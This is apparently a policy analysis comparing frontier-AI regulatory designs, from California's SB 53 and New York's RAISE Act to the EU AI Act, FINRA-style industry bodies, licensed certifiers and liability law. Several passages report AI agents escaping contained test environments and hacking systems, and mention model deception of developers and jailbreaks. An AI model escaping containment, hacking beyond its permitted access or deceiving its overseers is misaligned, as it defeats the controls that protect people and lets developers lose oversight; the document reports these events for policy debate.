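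Uniform duties should also be easier for outsiders to check, because journalists and researchers can compare documents that every developer has to publish. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions each year, to aim for definitions that are simple, that companies can apply to themselves before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A designation regime can be open too, and the CMA publishes its conduct requirements, but it is harder to tell whether a regulator has treated two companies fairly if their duties differ.

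UK supporters of regulation at the model level also argue that developers are better able to fix some problems than the businesses that use their models. One example is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Ritchie points out that the government can ask a few developers once to make their models resist jailbreaks, or ask thousands of businesses that have neither the expertise nor the access to do much about them. The comparison is with road safety, where the law regulates how people drive but also requires seatbelts in every car.

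Ritchie would start from the safety commitments that leading AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, including testing before release, and make them enforceable. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but it can't compel a company to cooperate or to fix the problems it finds. This is a good argument for regulating developers, but a regulator could also do that by designating the same few companies. The argument supports uniform duties mainly because most of the companies have already accepted a common list of commitments.

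### Promises that companies can rewrite

ARI's main evidence for binding duties is how companies have treated their voluntary ones. It says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own promises on safety in the past two years. ARI doesn't list the cases, but there are public examples from all three:

- In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model, and published its safety documentation only weeks later. Google had promised to report on the safety of major new models.
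- In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival.
- In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. About a week later it released the first model to which it applied that standard.

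These cases aren't equally serious. Google was late with a document, while OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies openly. A company may have good reasons to change a policy it wrote before it understood the problem. ARI argues that no outside standard limited how far the companies could go. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, seems to agree. Ritchie quotes him as saying that if one company's change to its self-regulation matters so much, that is "a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing".

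### California's SB 53

California turned some of these promises into legal duties with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law defines two tiers of developer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the legislation database AGORA). A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

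When releasing a new model, every frontier developer must publish basic information about it, such as its intended uses. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

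Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

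Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. This penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that had trained a huge model but earned $200 million would still have to report incidents, though it would not face the penalty for failing to. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The 10% ceiling in the EU and UK platform regimes would allow a fine of at least $50 million for the same company.

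SB 53 deals well with companies that split into subsidiaries. If Calderstone's three subsidiaries each earned $200 million, the law would count $600 million for each of them, because it includes companies under common control "directly or indirectly". That wording avoids the FRONTIER Act's doubt about directly owned subsidiaries. Birchfield, which adapts other companies' published models, would probably remain outside the law, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of computation. The legislators recognised this kind of gap and wrote that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation.

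The law's coverage is uniform, but its requirements are much less so. Each company writes its own framework, and the Attorney General can hold the company to it. Two developers with nearly identical models can therefore have different legal duties, and the one that promised more can break the law in more ways. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

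### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds and most of its duties but is stricter in places. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

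New York also comes closer to having a regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement about their identity and ownership, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the regime. The office publishes a list of those that have filed. A company's duties come from the statute and apply even if it never files, so the list only loosely resembles a register of designated firms.

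Illinois went further on verification with a July 2026 act that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the act has the same maximum penalties and start date as New York's, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

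An earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how these audits would work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and reports any material departures from the law's requirements, including the company's duty to follow its own framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but would not necessarily find that the company should have promised a better test.

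### The EU's AI Act

The *AI Act*, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its threshold to individual models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the US state laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission's criteria include the model's abilities, size and reach. One sign of reach is at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, similar to a figure in the DMA.

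The AI Act's procedure resembles the DMA's, but the Commission designates models rather than firms, and every provider of a designated model has the same statutory duties. Providers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which also relies on a safety framework that each company writes. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, finds that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the US state laws. The EU regime covers large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, for example, while the state laws concentrate on mass casualties and damage above $1 billion.

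The duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
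| Extra duties for larger companies | Revenue above $500m | Revenue above $500m | Revenue above $500m | No revenue test |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Independent audit or evaluation | Optional | Optional | Annual audit from 2028 | Not mandatory under the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of turnover or €15m |
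| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties in 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

### First experience of enforcement

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 concerns a framework that OpenAI wrote itself. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. In the framework, which the law requires and OpenAI published in May 2026, the company promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give it a tier from one to three for each.

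OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In the documents it published with them, OpenAI assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. The documents contained no tiers. According to the Midas Project, the framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53.

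Whatever the Attorney General or a court decides about the accusation, the case supports the argument that the public can check compliance. A small non-profit compared what OpenAI had promised with what it published, and no official had to investigate the company first. But a missing score is easy to spot, and an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether OpenAI had tested properly for loss of control. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had made a similar criticism, that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

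The case also shows a drawback of holding companies to their own words. If OpenAI had never promised to publish tiers, the accusation would have had a much weaker basis. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that their frameworks should be vaguer. And if the Attorney General treated each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI's maximum penalty would be $3 million.

A more serious event exposed a gap in the law itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake.

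The law's definitions suggest why. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A break-in that hurt nobody could easily fall outside these definitions.

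With clear thresholds, a company knows in advance what it must report, but the state may receive no official report of a near miss that would have taught it a lot. A regulator with power over OpenAI's individual duties could have required it to report every future escape from a test environment, whereas under SB 53 the legislature has to amend the law to add such a duty. In August 2026, OpenAI itself called on California to expand the law's safeguards, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

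The EU may soon test its rules on similar facts. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, an enforcer that can impose fines of up to 3% of turnover would have the same difficulty as one limited to $1 million, because the event happened before the point at which the law applies.

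*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, takes a more favourable view of SB 53's first year. Singer and colleagues argue that acting early can lock in bad rules, while waiting for evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Singer and colleagues think that much now depends on how California implements the law, including how detailed it expects frameworks to be and how it sorts incident reports. They also say that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that its ability to check companies' practices lags behind the trust it places in them.

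### Vague or out of date

Critics of uniform rules say that legislators must choose between general duties that allow almost anything and specific ones that soon become obsolete. SB 53 is open to the first complaint, because a company can describe its "approach" to all ten subjects without reaching any particular level of safety. Critics of the vetoed SB 1047 made the second complaint, because they expected its fixed compute threshold to go out of date (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

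Some defenders accept a degree of vagueness for now. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* similarly describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without stopping the technology from developing. On this view, a company can improve its framework as soon as it learns something, without waiting for a new statute, but the company can also make its framework worse just as quickly.

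ARI proposes dividing the work between the legislature and a regulator. The statute would name the five areas of risk, which the regulator could add to but not remove. The regulator would set minimum standards within each area and revise them periodically, using companies' published practices, government testing, independent research and inspection results. It would also review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

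ARI adds an emergency power for dangers that appear between reviews. Named senior officials could order a company to halt development, withdraw a model or add safeguards. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

This plan is a fairly good reply to the charge that uniform law can't keep up, because only the general structure stays fixed. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical standard as safety science advances, but never lower the margin of safety. That condition may be hard to apply. To replace a test that had proved useless, officials would have to show that the new one was at least as protective, and there is no common scale for comparing such tests. Some outdated requirements might survive because removing them looked risky.

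The plan also gives officials more discretion over individual companies than a simple statutory rule would. Federal teams would examine every developer continuously, a system ARI models on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. They would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Judging the framework often means assessing one company's models and methods, and the company will have reason to dispute the result. The plan avoids disputes over who should have duties, but some of the bargaining over what those duties mean would return later.

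California is moving in the same direction. On 18 November, the governor's office published recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) under which the state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now set themselves. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These proposals are not yet law, but they show how fast opinion has changed. A CSIS analysis that ran to June 2026 had found that shutdown requirements lacked significant support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one.

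*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, that would also make a regulator set common minimum standards. An under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and the thresholds could be changed by rule. The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed organisations to assess them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. Until Congress passes a law, duties are uniform only within each state, so a developer may have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours to report the same one in New York.

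A uniform law can handle many of the differences between developers by attaching conditions to its duties, which partly answers the argument that developers are too different to share one set. It could require any developer that publishes its model's weights to complete certain tests first, and any developer that runs a model on its own servers to monitor for misuse. A company would know from its own activities which duties applied to it, without a regulator having to name it. Conditions work less well when only one company does something, such as running thousands of unreleased agents on its own research. A rule covering that activity would apply to a single company, and officials would have to learn about that company in detail to write the rule.

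## The cases for industry-run standards and for existing law

If officials don't know enough to write detailed rules for AI developers, the industry could write them under a government agency that can overrule it. US stockbrokers are already regulated this way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, not-for-profit organisation, writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and penalises those that break the rules. In 2026 Google proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop another version. A rival view is that governments should make full use of liability, consumer, competition and sector-specific law before they give any company special status.

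### How FINRA works

A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join FINRA. Members fund it, mainly through fees based on their income, staff and trading. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), which reduces any incentive to fine firms to cover its costs.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, oversees FINRA. FINRA must file proposed rule changes with the SEC, which can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them. A firm that FINRA penalises can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

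FINRA can fine or suspend a firm, but its power to expel one is less certain. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't exercise that much power without government approval. A similar body for AI might face the same limit if it tried to shut a developer out of the market.

The public majority on FINRA's board may not last. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) describes a proposal, filed on 2 November, to have industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. The audit committee would keep its public majority. The existing safeguards date from 1996, when the SEC found that Nasdaq traders had exercised undue influence over FINRA's predecessor. FINRA argues that the predecessor's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict of interest.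 The SEC has not yet decided. Most of the AI proposals predate this filing. Thomas treats an independent majority as a primary defence against industry control.

### The proposals for AI

Google published its plan in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed in July with an essay proposing a Frontier AI Standards Body. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy summarise the proposal in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, review would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

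The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also want outsiders to test models before release and a single US-led body to set standards, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release.

Thomas gives the most detailed design. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The government supervisor could also designate companies that had clearly arranged their business to avoid the rules, so this plan still needs some designation. Members would elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three.

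Technical staff would draft the rules, the board would approve them, and the supervisor would have to approve them before they took effect. Thomas expects members to write only the minimum that the law demands unless pushed to go further. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. For example, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, the supervisor could have given the body three months to propose a rule on containment.

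Inspectors would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Every model, including those used only internally, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. If a company disputed a finding, the body would first try to settle on a remedy. Formal cases could go on appeal to the board, then the supervisor and finally a federal court.

The main attraction of an industry-run body is expertise. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Congress has already used such bodies for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. Members would also have a reason to want inspections, because each would want its rivals scrutinised.

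Supporters also argue that a FINRA-style body would be less exposed to political control. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies at will. Only the governors of a FINRA-style body would be beyond that power, because they would not be government officials. The president would still control the supervisor that approved the body's rules and budget, so the protection is partial. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to listed subjects and let courts review them.

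Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, including high pay and industry funding, but doubts that it would. US bank regulation suggests that Congress might grant some of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself through fees on those banks and sets its own pay, though its salaries are far below $1 million. The case for a private body is therefore strongest if frontier testing needs staff whom even a well-funded agency could not attract.

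### What became of the White House plan

According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal, the plan Bessent helped develop would create an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. In July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for an industry self-regulatory organisation, but work on it stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports. Thomas thinks the president could not have created the full system by executive order, because mandatory membership and binding rules need a statute, but could sponsor a voluntary forerunner.

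In mid-September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

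- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including controls to prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It mentions possible future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

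On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies will hire external auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Washington has so far adopted the FINRA model's outside inspections but not its binding rules or government supervisor.

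Under those deadlines, auditors could start work in December, before the standards are due in January. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, had already asked what AI inspectors would inspect against, since no written standard sets out what a frontier developer must do. In December, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures. To judge whether those procedures are good enough, the auditor will need the January standards to be fairly specific.

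### Problems of design

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could work, but worry about how it would be funded and governed. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute, NIST. They compare industry funding to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their securities. A public majority on the board may not solve this if its members develop conflicts of interest over time.

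Thomas proposes charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge. No single developer could then threaten the body's income so easily. But Google both rents out computing power and builds frontier models, so some of the body's income would still come from a company it inspects.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and say that AI companies should not fund any decisions about what "safe" means. Companies would instead fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This separates company money from the definition of safety more cleanly, but they don't identify who would provide the neutral funding.

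Gadinis offers accounting as a precedent. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, and the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it became more independent. From 2001, the people who wrote the standards worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. That arrangement took 28 years to reach, though, and a body for AI would need its independence much sooner.

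Thomas would require each new independent governor to win a majority vote from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. That should produce governors whom companies respect, but it also lets companies reject a candidate they expect to be troublesome.

An AI testing body would face a secrecy problem that FINRA doesn't. It might discover that a model can design a weapon, and foreign spies would want both that finding and the body's access to unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with security clearances help design the tests without controlling them. The body would publish overall ratings, give each company its own confidential results and classify the most dangerous details. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. The SEC, the reported choice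 in Bessent's plan, has far more experience with self-regulation but no staff equipped to evaluate cyber or biological threats.

Outside evaluators now see only what a company chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues would put funding and access to models, including internal ones, into the same multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Thomas's solution is stronger because a company that refused access could not lawfully deploy its model. Google's plan would have no such sanction during its voluntary period, when the body would be trying to establish its authority.

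The two articles also differ over staff. Thomas would let companies lend their engineers to the committees that draft rules, but have full-time employees do the inspections. Nguyen and colleagues would let company engineers help build shared tools, but want evaluation to become a separate profession, with scholarships and rules on conflicts of interest. Evaluators who expect to work for a developer next may hesitate to fail its model.

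Measurement is the hardest of these problems, because nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a frontier model is safe. Models can soon reach the top score on a test, and a developer can change a model after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and describe early results as provisional. Thomas's audits would cover monitoring after release, but the plan still relies on tests that a model must pass before deployment. A 30-day review could catch an obvious danger, but it would be a poor basis for promising the public that a model was safe.

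### Certifiers that compete

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes several competing private bodies, whereas a FINRA-style system has one that makes the rules for everyone. A government commission would license private certifiers that have the right expertise and enough independence from the industry. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to seek certification and from whom. A certified developer would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for harm) when someone else misused its model.

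The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or deceitfully, or if the certifier withdrew its certificate. The government could also revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. The protection would give companies a reason to join without a law forcing them to, and certifiers could try different standards.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, makes a related proposal in which governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, whereas certification is optional under Ball's plan. A government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, for example, and let private regulators find the cheapest way to meet it. Officials could then compare accident rates and revoke the licence of a regulator whose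 clients did badly.

Officials could not compare certifiers for frontier AI that way, because doing so would require observing the catastrophes they want to prevent. They would have to judge certifiers by near misses or the quality of their tests, which brings back the measurement problem. The market would also be very small. If three certifiers shared six developers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income. Strict licensing could discourage certifiers from offering lenient terms, but officials would need to understand the technology almost as well as the certifiers to enforce it.

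### The case for existing law

Ball's plan trades away some of the liability that supporters of existing law want to rely on. They can point out that negligence and product liability cover companies of every size. Birchfield, the invented company that adapts other companies' models, could face a lawsuit on the same terms as the much larger Ashgrove. Nobody would have to define a frontier developer or keep updating a threshold.

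Liability also makes use of what companies know. A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for good precautions, including ones no official has considered. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out when this works. Liability works well when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. It also saves money, because courts only get involved after someone suffers harm. It works badly when a company could not pay for the harm, or when victims might never identify who caused it.

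Both sides of that analysis apply to frontier AI. Developers know more about their models than officials do, but none of them could compensate the world for a pandemic. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of larger damages gives it no further reason to be careful.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $200,000 of damage to another company's systems. Ordinary compensation would hardly deter a developer that earns billions. Under Weil's approach, a court could add a sum based on the chance that such an escape would have killed many people.

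The court would have to estimate that chance, and US constitutional law would probably limit the award. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, which here would mean less than $2 million. Legislators would have to change the law for Weil's idea to have its full effect, and the idea would then no longer be an argument for relying on existing law. Even then, they might not be able to remove the constitutional limit.

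EU lawmakers have already strengthened liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by a defective system do not have to prove that its maker was careless. Courts can also order the maker to disclose evidence. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Regulators can enforce consumer law before anyone is hurt. If a developer promises the public that it tests every model for a certain danger and then doesn't, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat the promise as deceptive. A settlement with the Commission can also place detailed duties on one company. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook included a $5 billion penalty and a 20-year order that required an independent privacy committee and outside assessments. That order closely resembles firm-specific regulation, but the Commission obtained it only after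 alleging that Facebook had broken an earlier one.

Sector regulators can add rules for AI in medicine or banking, but they are unlikely to find a flaw that a model acquired in training. Competition law helps least with safety and could obstruct it. If rival developers agreed to delay dangerous models, they might face accusations of illegally agreeing to restrict output. Thomas therefore wants Congress to exempt safety cooperation from competition law.

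Critics of designation also say that special status harms designated companies and their customers. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) that governments should enforce existing rules, regulate sectors and treat firms equally. In a 2021 report for ITIF, Aurelien Portuese called the DMA "precautionary antitrust" because it bans conduct without proof of harm in each case. Scholars at the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) have raised similar objections to the DMA and to the UK's plans for strategic market status.

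These critics can cite some real drawbacks. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States, a delay that many observers linked to the DMA. In 2024 Apple held back several new features from EU users and blamed the same law. But this evidence concerns competition rules and consumer products. When a safety regulator delays a model to test whether it helps people make weapons, the benefit may far outweigh the harm of waiting. Portuese's objection to precaution is also weaker for irreversible harms.

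Both organisations have received money from companies with an interest in the outcome. ITIF's published list of supporters has included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which the EU has designated as gatekeepers. ICLE says it takes money from companies on both sides of the issues it studies, and Google has named ICLE among the groups it supports. The two organisations' examples of delayed products are easy to check, but other researchers should test any estimates of what designation costs the wider economy.

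### Who writes, who sees and who compels

The alternatives differ from UK-style designation mainly in who holds three powers.

| | Who writes the duties | Who sees inside the company | Who can compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-style designation | Regulator, within types set by law | Regulator | Regulator, subject to appeal |
| FINRA-style body (Thomas) | Industry-funded body, with the supervisor's approval | The body's inspectors | The body or its supervisor |
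| White House accord | The companies, in talks with officials | Auditors the companies hire | Each company's own board |
| Licensed certifiers (Ball) | Certifier | Certifier the company chooses | Certifier, by ending liability protection |
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Government sets results; private regulators set methods | Private regulator the company hires | Private regulator |
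| Existing law | Legislators and courts, in general terms | Investigating agencies, or opponents in a lawsuit | Courts and agencies, usually after a violation |

Suppose Ashgrove's staff find, a month before release, that a new model gives unusually good advice on making a pathogen. A designation regulator with safety powers could order Ashgrove to fix the model without changing anyone else's duties, but it would need an urgent procedure to act within the month. Thomas's body could refuse to clear the model if it failed a test that applied to every member. If no existing test covered the danger, the supervisor would have to ask for a new rule or write one itself.

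Under Ball's plan, the certifier could threaten to withdraw its certificate, but Ashgrove could release the model anyway and risk lawsuits. Under the accord, the finding would go to Ashgrove's board, which also has to consider how a delay would affect sales. Under existing law, outsiders might first learn of the finding years later, when a victim's lawyers obtained the company's emails.

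## Whether rules made for market power can guard against catastrophe

Telecoms and digital markets regulators designate firms to protect people who do business with those firms. They would first assess Ashgrove's power over its customers and rivals, which would reveal little about whether its new model could help someone make a pathogen. The harms they address, such as high prices or a lack of choice, usually build up over years, and a later decision can often remedy them. A safety regulator would be protecting people who may never have heard of the company from harm that might be permanent.

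Harms from market power and harms from AI differ partly in degree. A rival that goes bankrupt during a long investigation doesn't come back, and many harms from AI are small enough to correct later. But rules for frontier AI would exist mainly to prevent harms that nobody can correct.

### Market power and hazard

Birchfield, the invented company that adapts other companies' models, has almost no market power. If it doubled its prices, its customers would go elsewhere within weeks. With revenue of, say, $300 million, it would be far too small for the CMA to designate. It wouldn't meet a test like Ofcom's either, because it cannot act independently of its competitors. Yet one of its models might give better advice on making a pathogen than any other model. Customers' ability to switch to a rival would not protect the people the pathogen would infect.

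The European Commission has designated Apple as a gatekeeper because so many businesses reach their customers through its devices, and Apple would remain one even if it gave up AI altogether. Siri AI, the assistant Apple announced in June 2026, runs on Google's Gemini models, according to Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026). Apple decides how well other assistants work on an iPhone, but Google trained the models and is better placed to know what they can do.

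Power and hazard do overlap, because only rich companies can afford to train the largest models. A spending trigger relies on that overlap.

The two aims can also conflict, for example when a developer publishes its model's weights. A competition regulator might welcome this because customers can then run the model themselves, which removes much of the developer's power over them, but it might worry a safety regulator because the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

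### Which features would still work

A safety regulator would need a completely different trigger for designation, based on evidence about what a company's models can do, how well it secures them and how it uses them internally, rather than on market shares and barriers to entry. It could keep much of the surrounding procedure, such as investigating, consulting, publishing its reasons and looking several years ahead, though looking ahead would mean forecasting abilities that no model has yet.

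A regime meant to prevent catastrophe would also drop most of the duties used to regulate market power. The three objectives of the CMA's conduct requirements all concern a firm's users, so the CMA almost certainly couldn't require a developer to test whether its model helps with biological weapons. Some standard competition duties would be dangerous. Telecoms regulators can make an operator share its network with rivals, but if a developer had to share an unreleased model, more people could misuse it or let someone steal it.

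A safety law also couldn't keep the UK defence that conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm, because a model might benefit its users a great deal while putting other people at risk. The DMA's independent compliance function and the CMA's power to make a firm perform a test are among the provisions that transfer best, because they help a regulator check whether a firm is meeting its other duties.

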